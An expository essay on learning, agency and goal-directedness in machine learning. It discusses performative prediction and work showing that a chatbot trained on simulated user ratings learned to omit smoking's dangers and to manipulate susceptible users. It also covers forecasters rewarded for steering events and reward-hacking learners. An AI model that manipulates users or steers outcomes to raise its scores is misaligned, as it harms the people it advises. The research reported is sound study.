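Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, trace collapse to examples that a network can't fit consistently. They trained a network to match codes for handwritten digits with learned codes for their labels. With the full gradient, accuracy on the training data rose and then fell while the loss kept falling. In their simplified model, a few misfit examples slowly pull the classes together. When they blocked part of the gradient and added a predictor, the distance between classes levelled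 off and accuracy stayed high, at a higher loss. This experiment lasted 200 passes through the data, and they caution that rare collapses remain possible in longer training.

All this explains how the methods avoid a bad solution better than it explains why they find a good one. When Ponce and colleagues trained a video model for 300,000 steps, its parameters never settled under either rule. The model's accuracy at recognising actions rose at first, then fell under the SimSiam rule and levelled off under BYOL's. Ponce and colleagues conclude that the methods learn something, but that exactly what is still unclear.

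Blocking part of the gradient can be necessary to reach the correct solution. MeanFlow trains networks to generate pictures in very few steps. The full gradient of its loss isn't zero at the correct solution, so gradient descent would move away from it. Shen and colleagues proved that when the stop-gradient is placed as in their general scheme, the correct solution is the only point where training can come to rest.

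### Learning by storing examples

A nearest-neighbour program for labelling photographs trains by storing labelled examples. Given a new photograph, it finds the most similar one in its collection and repeats that label. It minimises a distance when it answers, but it calculates no loss and adjusts no parameters during training.

The nearest-neighbour rule still learns. Suppose that, among photographs that look nearly identical, 10 per cent show crocodiles and the rest show logs. The best possible classifier always answers "log" and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the most similar example, so it is wrong when that label differs from the new photograph's, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, under mild conditions and with unlimited examples, the rule's error rate is never more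 than twice the lowest possible.

This program labels every stored photograph correctly, because each is its own nearest neighbour, so one could say that it minimises the training loss. But many other classifiers also label the stored photographs correctly, and no step of the training compared these classifiers. Engineers often optimise the measure of similarity or the number of neighbours that vote, but the basic method doesn't require this optimisation.

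### Weaker versions of the claim

Each step of any learning rule follows the slope of some function, if the function can change from step to step. This is true of TD learning with its target held fixed, and of each player in a GAN. It is also true of a program that changes its weights θ at random, because a step in the direction v follows the slope of the function v·θ. The fact that each step follows some slope therefore does little to support the claim about procedures.

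A weaker requirement is that some quantity improves during training. For the one-way tram, the squared distance between the estimates and their final values falls continuously if the steps are small. But the rule doesn't use this distance, and calculating it would require the final values in advance. Mathematicians can construct a similar quantity for any rule that reliably settles at one point, so finding one shows little more than that the rule settles. No such quantity exists for the players circling the origin.

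None of this refutes the claim about problems, or the reward hypothesis, which is about goals rather than methods. One can score value estimates by their average squared error and a nearest-neighbour classifier by its chance of being right. One can score a GAN's generator by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its pictures and real ones, where lower is better. In the original GAN design, training the generator would be gradient descent on that divergence if the discriminator were always the best possible. BYOL and SimSiam are harder to fit in, because collapse minimises their written loss. Their users can still score the codes by how well they work in later tasks, such as recognising actions in videos, but that score plays no part in the training.

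## Outputs that change later inputs

A robot's move changes the situation it faces next, whereas a classifier's label has no effect on the next photograph. Both tasks can be written as maximising an expected reward, but that formula doesn't show this difference. The difference matters because training can favour an output for its later effects only if the output has such effects and they influence the feedback.

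### AlexNet and DQN

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that agents differ from other systems because their outputs change their later inputs. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory, under which a system acts when it has learnt to respond to something in its surroundings through an internal state that correlates with that thing. A bird that has learnt to peck at red pellets meets this condition. So does AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which has learnt to answer "panda" when its internal activity shows a pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas. Butlin concludes that the theory is too lenient, because AlexNet performs a function, as a heart does, but pursues no goal.

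DQN (deep Q-network) learnt to play Atari video games from the screen and the score, using Q-learning. Suppose a key in one game earns nothing by itself but opens a door worth 100 points. Once DQN has opened the door a few times, its estimate of the value of doing so approaches 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the update after DQN next picks up the key moves its estimate for that action towards 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90. DQN learns to pick up the key because this leads to the door.

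AlexNet's training can't produce anything similar. Its outputs don't affect which picture comes next, and even if they did, each update would depend only on the current picture and its correct label.

Butlin therefore defines an agent by two conditions. Learning must help to explain why it responds to different inputs with different outputs, at least some of the time. And the process behind these outputs must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and that its function is to promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode. The definition gives these verdicts:

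| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | yes | learning passes credit back to earlier acts |
| Program that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it | yes | it picks acts for the rewards its learnt model predicts |
| Planner that gets its model from a programmer | no | it looks ahead but has learnt nothing |
| Typical program for a bandit problem | no | its acts don't change the situation |
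| Reinforcement learner that engineers froze after training | yes | its outputs still result from the right kind of learning |
| Network trained on labels to copy DQN's moves | no | the copying used no information about later effects |
| Language model trained only to predict text | no | its predictions didn't affect its training inputs |

Butlin's verdict on planners shows that agency in this sense differs from the claim about trained systems. A planner that knows the odds of slipping on the ramp chooses its acts for their consequences, but Butlin excludes it because its behaviour depends too much on what its designers knew. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had asked Dretske why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Butlin answers briefly that otherwise thermostats would count as agents, as would a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, though he concedes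 that a full justification would need more. This answer doesn't justify excluding the planner, which, unlike a thermostat, compares the consequences of its options.

The copied network raises a harder problem. If engineers recorded DQN's move on every possible screen and trained a second network until it made exactly the same moves, the copy would pick up the key too, yet only DQN would count as an agent. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a perfect replica of a living adult forms by chance in a swamp. A theory that requires a history of learning implies that this "swampman" isn't an agent at first, and Butlin accepts this implication.

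One could instead define action by the reasoning just before an output. Butlin replies that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning at that point, so such a definition would struggle to tell them apart. That is a good reply if the aim is to explain how a system came to behave as it does. But a system's history helps predict what it will do next only as evidence of how it works now. If DQN and its copy worked the same way inside, they would respond identically to any new screen.

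*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* defends the unifying view and argues against the distinction between tools and agents. It quotes Holden Karnofsky, who argued that Google Maps scores routes and displays the best one, but has no utility that it seeks to maximise and no reason to trick the user. The essay replies that drivers follow the directions, which changes the traffic. It also argues that programs learn better if they can choose their own data and computations, and that an agent can always match a tool by taking no other actions. It concludes that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems".

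These are reasons for engineers to prefer systems that act, but they don't show that a route finder already selects routes for their effect on traffic. If it sends everyone down the same street, it may cause a jam there even if nothing in its design favoured jams.

### Language models that learn from later turns

During pretraining, the next word comes from a document, regardless of what the model predicted. When the model writes, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Butlin points out that the ability to plan ahead would be useful here, but that pretraining can't have taught the model to choose words for their effects on later inputs. Even in 2022, this didn't apply to every language model. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. Developers now commonly use rewards to train the models they deploy, so most users no longer deal with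 models trained only to predict text.

Whether reward training makes a language model an agent in this sense depends on what counts as one output. If a whole answer is one output and the prompts are unrelated, the model faces a bandit problem and isn't an agent. If each token is an output, every token changes the next input and the reward comes at the end, so training can favour an early token for what it makes possible later. For example, the network that learnt to multiply 50 numbers got no direct reward for writing down the first intermediate product, but doing so made a correct answer more likely.

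The second description fits the training better, because the update changes the probability of each token according to the reward for the whole answer. This resembles Monte Carlo control, a simple method that averages the total reward following each action. Butlin considers Monte Carlo control sufficient for agency.

Training on whole conversations removes the ambiguity. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a frozen second model plays the user and responds to each of the agent's replies. The GRPO algorithm compares the rewards of several complete conversations about the same task. The loss covers only the agent's words, but the user's messages remain in the agent's input. A question that completes no part of the task can therefore become more likely if the user's answer helps the agent succeed.

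*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes several other methods of this kind and tests a variation in which part of the user's reply never reaches the agent. Agents trained with these incomplete replies handled them no better than agents trained with complete replies.

### Forecasts that alter the event

Predictions can change later data even if nobody trained the predictor to do so. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their first example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

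Suppose a newspaper announces p as the chance of a run on a bank. Some readers withdraw their money in response, so the actual chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. If the newspaper announced 0.2, the actual chance would be 0.32, and the forecast would be wrong. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The table shows the expected log score, for which higher is better.

| Announced chance | Actual chance | Entropy of the event | Cost of inaccuracy | Expected score |
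|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.613 | 0.053 | −0.665 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.664 | 0.015 | −0.679 |
| 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.613 | 0.053 | −0.665 |

The score is minus the sum of the entropy and a penalty for inaccuracy, the KL divergence. Announcing 0.83 loses 0.053 because the forecast is too high, but gains 0.081 because it makes the event easier to predict. A forecaster who maximises the expected score will therefore influence the event to make it more predictable. The best announcements are about 0.83 and 0.17, which score equally well, so this forecaster has no preference about whether the bank survives. Under the Brier score, the best announcements are 0 and 1. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run is 0.8 and the average loss is 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the self-consistent forecast.

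Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be that model's loss on a data point z.

- A model is performatively optimal if its θ minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ). Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data.
- A model is performatively stable if no other θ′ has a lower average of ℓ(z; θ′) over data from D(θ). The data stay fixed while one compares the models.

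In the newspaper example, a forecast of 0.5 is stable, and the forecasts near 0.83 and 0.17 are optimal. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that, in general, neither property implies the other.

Ordinary retraining is a search for stability. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and sets each month's forecast to the share that had a run the month before. If its first forecast is 0.8, the next three are 0.68, 0.61 and 0.56, and later ones approach 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online method converges to stability if its average regret falls to zero.

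Gradient methods show what retraining leaves out. Write c for the actual chance. If the newspaper treats c as fixed, the slope of the expected log score is

(c − p)/(p(1 − p))

The full slope has an additional term, 0.6 ln(p/(1 − p)), for the forecast's effect on the event. At p = 0.6 the first expression is −0.167 and the additional term is 0.243, so the full slope is 0.076. Retraining uses only the first expression and therefore lowers the forecast towards 0.5, whereas a score maximiser would raise it. Omitting part of the slope changes where learning ends up, as with the stop-gradient in SimSiam, and in this case it removes the incentive to influence the event through the forecast.

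A retrained forecaster can still have a large effect on what it forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a bank example with three self-consistent forecasts: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. With their formula, a newspaper that starts at 50 per cent and keeps retraining drifts down to 10 per cent, while one that starts at 70 per cent drifts up to 90. Neither was selected for causing or preventing a run, but the starting forecast largely determines whether one happens. The newspaper that settles at 90 per cent won't find the problem in its records, because runs do then occur 90 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that the data a stable predictor induces can't refute its optimality.

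Perdomo and colleagues say that any such problem can be reframed as reinforcement learning or a bandit problem, but that this loses much of what makes it interesting and possible to analyse. For example, if the reward is the forecaster's score, the steering forecast solves the reframed problem, and the stable forecast is just a policy with a lower reward.

### Can a better score prevent steering?

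Proper scores reward honest forecasts when the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that when a forecast can affect a yes-or-no event, strictly proper scores can reward manipulating the event. It also proposes a class of scores that avoids this in a model with audits.

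Oesterheld and colleagues found that for every strictly proper score, there are situations in which the only self-consistent forecast isn't the best one. They also found that if the event's response to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

For yes-or-no events, a short calculation shows how large the error is. Let f(p) be the actual chance after the announcement p, and let G(p) again be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the chance is p. The expected score of announcing p is now G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). Setting its slope to zero gives

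p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p)

The left-hand side is the forecast's error. It is small if G′ is small compared with G″, as it is for a steep exponential. With G′(p) = e^(60p), the ratio G′/G″ is 1/60, so the error in the newspaper example is 0.6/60 = 0.01. The best announcement is 0.525, and the actual chance is then 0.515.

This accuracy comes with extremely uneven penalties. The exponential score penalises a given error about 22,000 times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every score with such an accuracy guarantee has this kind of unevenness. The forecaster also still prefers some self-consistent forecasts to others. Under this score, it prefers 90 per cent among the three in their bank example, which makes a run likely. For three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for all responses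 of a given strength. In their simulations with five outcomes and the quadratic score, the average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains why this can create a new reason to lie. In an example from Othman and Sandholm, a manager will pick whichever of two projects seems more likely to succeed. The true chances are 50 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B. If the adviser reports these honestly, the manager picks A and the adviser's expected log score is −0.693. If the adviser puts A's chance at 20 per cent instead, the manager picks B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the adviser's expected score rises to −0.562.

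Hudson proposes rewarding each of two advisers with their own score minus the other's. Neither then gains by making the project more predictable, because that raises both scores equally. If the manager uses the more favourable forecast for each project, an adviser who gives A only a 20 per cent chance can't prevent its selection while the other is honest, and scores 0.223 less than the other on average. Hudson proved that the manager picks the better project in every equilibrium. In a toy environment, training models on the difference in scores also removed manipulation they had already learnt.

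### Learners that shift their own data

A predictor may come to steer events even if engineers never train it on the effects of its predictions. Hudson lists four ways this could happen. The model might search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. A selection pressure other than gradient descent, such as competition between companies, might favour steering. A model trained only on historical data might generalise in an unexpected way once its predictions affect events. Or developers might build powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradients.

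In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of selection. In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round, both of which average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, predicting 0.51 for the second adds 0.26 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by 1 in the next round.

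Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the step size. It trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. The loss function was unchanged, but in large populations the learners now often predicted more than 0.5. Those that happened to do so had lower losses later, so the procedure copied them.

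A second test used reinforcement learning with a discount factor of zero, so that only the immediate reward should count. The learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more right away, but always cooperating gives 0 per round and always defecting gives −0.5. REINFORCE learnt to defect, as intended. With population-based training added, learners often cooperated, even when the procedure compared them after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and so tends to have a higher reward when the procedure compares learners.

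Q-learning sometimes failed this test even without outer selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The learner usually repeats its last move, so its estimate for cooperating comes mainly from rounds with a reward of 0, and its estimate for defecting mainly from rounds with a reward of −0.5. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner ignores the future.

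These results also complicate the contrast between AlexNet and DQN. Each predictor in the first test learns from the correct answers, as AlexNet does, but the copying step selects predictors partly for their effects on later inputs. Learning and copying together might therefore produce agents by Butlin's definition, so engineers have to check everything that determines which models are kept, not just the loss.

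Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each investment. This mostly worked in the two simple tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It didn't work well in a simulated news service, where recommended articles changed readers' interests and drove some readers away. Population-based training made predictions in that simulation accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Because such shifts were built into the simulation, it shows that selection can amplify them but doesn't show how common they are in real services.

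### Recommenders and chatbots

A recommender on a real platform learns from behaviour that it has helped to cause. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep. Among randomly chosen users who got the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign week. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

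Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some of these users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. The campaign produced the missing data, and the recommender then showed them more. The random assignment makes the rise in use convincing. Luo and colleagues' explanation for the rise is less certain, though later changes in the kinds of videos users received support it. However, the campaign was chosen by people, not by the recommender, so this is an example of a system learning from a shift in its data rather than of training selecting a system for causing one.

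Researchers can follow such loops for longer in simulations. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate 5,000 buyers of office products and 20,000 buyers of toys. In each of 15 cycles, every buyer chose one recommended item, and the recommender retrained on the choices. Recommenders that generate each item's code piece by piece generally kept showing a wider range of products than traditional ones that score a fixed list. Larger models also preserved more variety. But the codes the generative recommenders produced could still become less varied over time.

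*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop between language models and their users. In its simulations, the loop made people's beliefs less diverse. In real chat logs, the paper found that conceptual diversity fell when new model versions were released, which it treats as partial support for its hypothesis.

Neither of these studies tests whether training favours outputs because they change people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) comes closer, since it compares myopic recommenders with ones trained by reinforcement learning and estimates, before deployment, how each would change users' preferences. Penalising unwanted changes kept simulated users' preference shifts closer to those the researchers had defined as safe.

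Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in language models, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decides and returns to the conversation. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The researchers call this setting unrealistic, but it isolates the mechanism, because the training favoured advice for its effect on what the user did and said next.

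In another setting, users talked about a harmful desire and rated the chatbot's single reply at once. This was a bandit problem, if a whole reply counts as one output, because there was no later input. The chatbot still learnt to encourage users who rewarded encouragement. When only 2 per cent of users did so, it learnt to recognise them from hints about their character and gave the others appropriate advice. So training that ignores effects on later inputs can still produce manipulation if people reward it immediately.

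## Whether a trained system maximises anything

The chatbot that learnt to encourage smoking got better ratings for doing so. Everything it did in training fits both the description that it was maximising its ratings and the description that it had acquired a habit of leaving out the dangers. The two descriptions differ in what the chatbot would do if it had evidence that encouragement no longer raised its ratings. A maximiser would change its advice at once, whereas a chatbot with the habit would keep leaving out the dangers until further training removed the habit. The claim that a trained system maximises something is about differences of this kind, but many ways of stating it turn out to have no content.

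### A utility function for any behaviour

Saying that a system maximises some utility function rules out no behaviour, because we can define a function that fits whatever the system does. For example, consider a robot that only twitches, making one particular movement in each situation. If that movement earns a reward of +1 and every other movement earns −1, the robot gets the highest possible reward at every step. The same construction works for AlphaZero, a thermostat and a falling stone.

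Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 post *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that an agent can maximise expected utility without pursuing goals in the ordinary sense. He was answering a common argument about advanced AI. If an agent's preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, others can sometimes offer it a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave it poorer. A very capable AI would presumably avoid such losses, so it would maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. Shah rejected the last step, using the example of the twitching robot. A utility function can assign 1 to every history of the world in which the robot twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to all others. The robot maximises this function perfectly, though it isn't pursuing any goal in the ordinary sense.

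Grace (2021) sets out the argument. Any observable behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, so knowing that a creature maximises it tells us nothing about how the creature behaves. In particular, it doesn't tell us that the creature's behaviour is goal-directed, unless all behaviour is. Grace adds a step to show that the dispute is about more than words. Not all behaviour endangers humanity, so a notion of goal-directedness that fits any behaviour can't imply danger.

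One reply is that removing conflicts from a system that already looks roughly goal-directed should make it look more so. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. A trader could sell it a red ball for fifteen blue balls and buy it back for ten. If the creature becomes more coherent, it will more likely settle on a price of twelve than acquire a desire for one exact sequence of trades. The reply seems plausible, but its conclusion depends on the starting point, and the twitching robot has no conflicts to remove.

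### Short descriptions

Another reply is that some utility function always exists but may not be useful. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* argues that something's behaviour will seem goal-directed to you if it is useful for you to model it as a utility maximiser. A natural way to make this precise is to require a short utility function. For AlphaZero, "win the game" is far shorter than a table of its moves in every chess position.

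Requiring the utility function to be short doesn't help on its own. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the robot's twitches is 1,000 bits long. We can write a utility function that runs this program and gives 1 to the movement it outputs and 0 to any other. If the added code takes 50 bits, the utility function takes 1,050. Any behaviour with a short description therefore has a short utility function.

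A defender can answer that the wrapper makes the description longer, at 1,050 bits rather than 1,000, whereas "win the game" makes it much shorter. But getting moves out of "win the game" also requires a planner, and a planner with a goal is just another program. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes the corresponding point about mechanical descriptions. If computing time is ignored, a mechanical description of an agent is longer than a description in terms of goals by at most the fixed length of a program that interprets agents. The wrapper sets a similar limit in the other direction, so the two kinds of description never differ in length by more than a constant, whatever the system.

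Penalising computing time breaks the tie, because planning is slow. Orseau and colleagues then face the opposite problem, that everything may look like an agent if the penalty applies to every calculation a device makes but not to an agent's planning. They suggest compensating by, for example, counting each bit of an agent's utility function twice.

A short, exact utility function can still be useless as a guide to a system's goals. The crocodile classifier's last step turns a raw score z for each label into a probability p. For every photograph, these probabilities are exactly the ones that maximise Σ p z plus the entropy of p. With scores of 3.48 for "crocodile" and 0 for "log", the maximum is at a probability of 0.97 for "crocodile". But this "utility" is calculated from the network's own intermediate numbers, and has no term for swimmers or for whether the label is correct.

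### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues took up an idea of Daniel Dennett's, that one may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this is a good way to predict it. They compare two families of explanation. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" acts, with occasional mistakes, to achieve some goal. If both families start with equal credence, Bayes's rule gives

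P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_d is the same average for devices.

The test used a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react only to what is in front of them and to their own last move, while each agent heads for one of the balloons. The table shows each explanation's total log loss, where lower is better.

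| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the direct route, the difference of 6.85 (before rounding) makes an agent about 940 times as probable as a device. The clumsy route also counts as an agent's, because simple reactions would hardly ever lead to that balloon.

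Whether a system looks more like an agent or a device depends on which explanations are compared. One trajectory heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. Explaining it as a device gives a loss of 64.5, which is lower than the 92.1 for an agent with a single goal but higher than the 30.3 for an agent that can change goals. Similarly, the triangle that turns at walls might look more like an agent if the possible goals included avoiding walls, rather than only reaching one of the four balloons.

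On Orseau and colleagues' account, a purely reactive system can be an agent, so calling a system an agent does not describe how it works inside. AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, contained a network that could play well without looking ahead. They regard this network as a strong candidate for the agent description because "it wants to win" is much simpler than a list of its weights.

### How much a goal helps to predict

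MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. Take a utility function U. For every level of expected utility that a policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent pursuing U with more or less skill and assuming nothing else. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better the best of them predicts the actual policy π than blind guessing does:

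MEG_U(π) = max E_π [Σ (ln q(d|s) − ln(1/n))]

The maximum is over the policies q just described, the sum is over decisions, d is the act in situation s, and n is the number of possible acts.

In the paper's example, a mouse smells whether some cheese is to its left or right and then moves one way. Utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best predictor also gives this a probability of 80 per cent, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19. Other mice score as follows.

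| Mouse | MEG towards the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 |
| Always moves left | 0 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0.69 |

A mouse that avoids cheese scores as highly as one that seeks it, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that always moves left gets the cheese half the time, but knowing about the cheese doesn't help predict its movements.

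If the utility function may refer to the mouse's own movements, however, the mouse that always moves left scores 0.69 for wanting to move left, and the trivial argument applies again. MacDermott and colleagues block it by leaving a system's actions out of the utility function and counting only their effects. They note that otherwise every deterministic policy would be maximally goal-directed, and that scoring a language model with a utility function over the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful.

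Even with this restriction, the score doesn't separate classifiers from agents as Butlin's criterion does. The mathematics of the cheese example also applies to a network that labels photographs "crocodile" or "log", with the photograph in place of the cheese's position, the label in place of the movement, and getting the label right in place of getting the cheese. A perfect classifier therefore scores 0.69 for pursuing correct labels. If a warden closes the river whenever the network answers "crocodile", the network also scores 0.69 for closing the river exactly when there is a crocodile in it, though it has no information about the river.

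MEG is best understood as a measure of the evidence that a policy is pursuing a goal. In a grid experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The policy was still optimal, but its score for that goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy is nearly optimal for many reward functions that give reward only rarely.

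All these measures use situations in which someone has observed the system. Two policies that act alike in those situations can get the same score but act differently in new ones.

### Reward as a goal and reward as a selector

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained a network with the coin always at the far right end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the network often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so it hadn't simply failed. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward didn't distinguish between the two goals.

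Evan Hubinger and colleagues had described this possibility in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They define an optimiser more strictly than the measures above do, as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser under this definition, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. They argued that training might produce such a search because a search can handle situations that stored reactions don't cover, and can be more compact than a long list of reactions. But searching takes computation each time the system acts, and stored reactions may be enough if the situations don't vary much. If training does produce a search, its objective only has to agree with the reward on the training examples.

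CoinRun shows that a trained network can fail to do what it was rewarded for, but not that the network contains a search. A network that reacted by running right and jumping over obstacles, without any search, would also run past the coin.

Alex Turner went further in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Policy-gradient training strengthens whatever produced an action in proportion to the reward, but the network need not receive the reward as an input, and the update contains no instruction to seek more of it. Turner imagines someone who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its calculations are about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those calculations. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, no update has strengthened button-pressing. On this view, training uses reward to select among the tendencies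 a system already shows, much as a breeder selects dogs, and the system need not care about reward itself.

The argument shows that training a system on reward doesn't by itself make it want reward, but it doesn't rule out that some system will. A network that predicted what would earn reward and then did it would earn a lot, so training would keep that tendency if it ever arose. A language model that has read about how engineers train such models has information it could use to make those predictions. And AlphaZero's designers built its search to compare moves by their predicted results.

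The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, suggests that a model trained only to predict text can simulate characters that are agents without being an agent itself. It compares such a model to the laws of physics, which govern creatures with goals but don't have those goals. For example, because log loss rewards the true probabilities, the best model of weak players' chess games blunders as often as they do. It doesn't play to win, although it can continue the games of players who do. This account describes which predictions log loss rewards, but doesn't establish how a network produces them internally. It also applies less well after later training, which makes one character, the assistant, far more likely than the rest.

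### Utilities fitted to language models

These arguments were mostly about what training might produce. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in language models' actual choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a bell curve of possible utilities to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

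Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

A model that chose at random would form a cycle, picking x over y, y over z and z over x, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent of sets. Utilities also fitted larger models' choices better, and these models' utilities for gambles came closer to the average utility of the possible results. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

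The absence of cycles in a model's preferences is weak evidence that it maximises anything. A program that always picked the description with fewer letters would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. The gambles are a better test, because a gamble's utility should be the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, and letter counts wouldn't follow that rule. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

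The most widely noticed results in "Utility Engineering" were exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, the paper fitted a curve, a ln N + b, to the model's utility for saving N lives, then calculated which numbers of lives had equal utility. GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing people from one country above those from another.

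### How stable the choices are

A forced choice produces an answer even when a model has no preference between the options. If a slight association favours the same option each time, the fitted utilities will show a strong preference for it. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when the possible answers included indifference. They also gave five models survey questions with four possible answers. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

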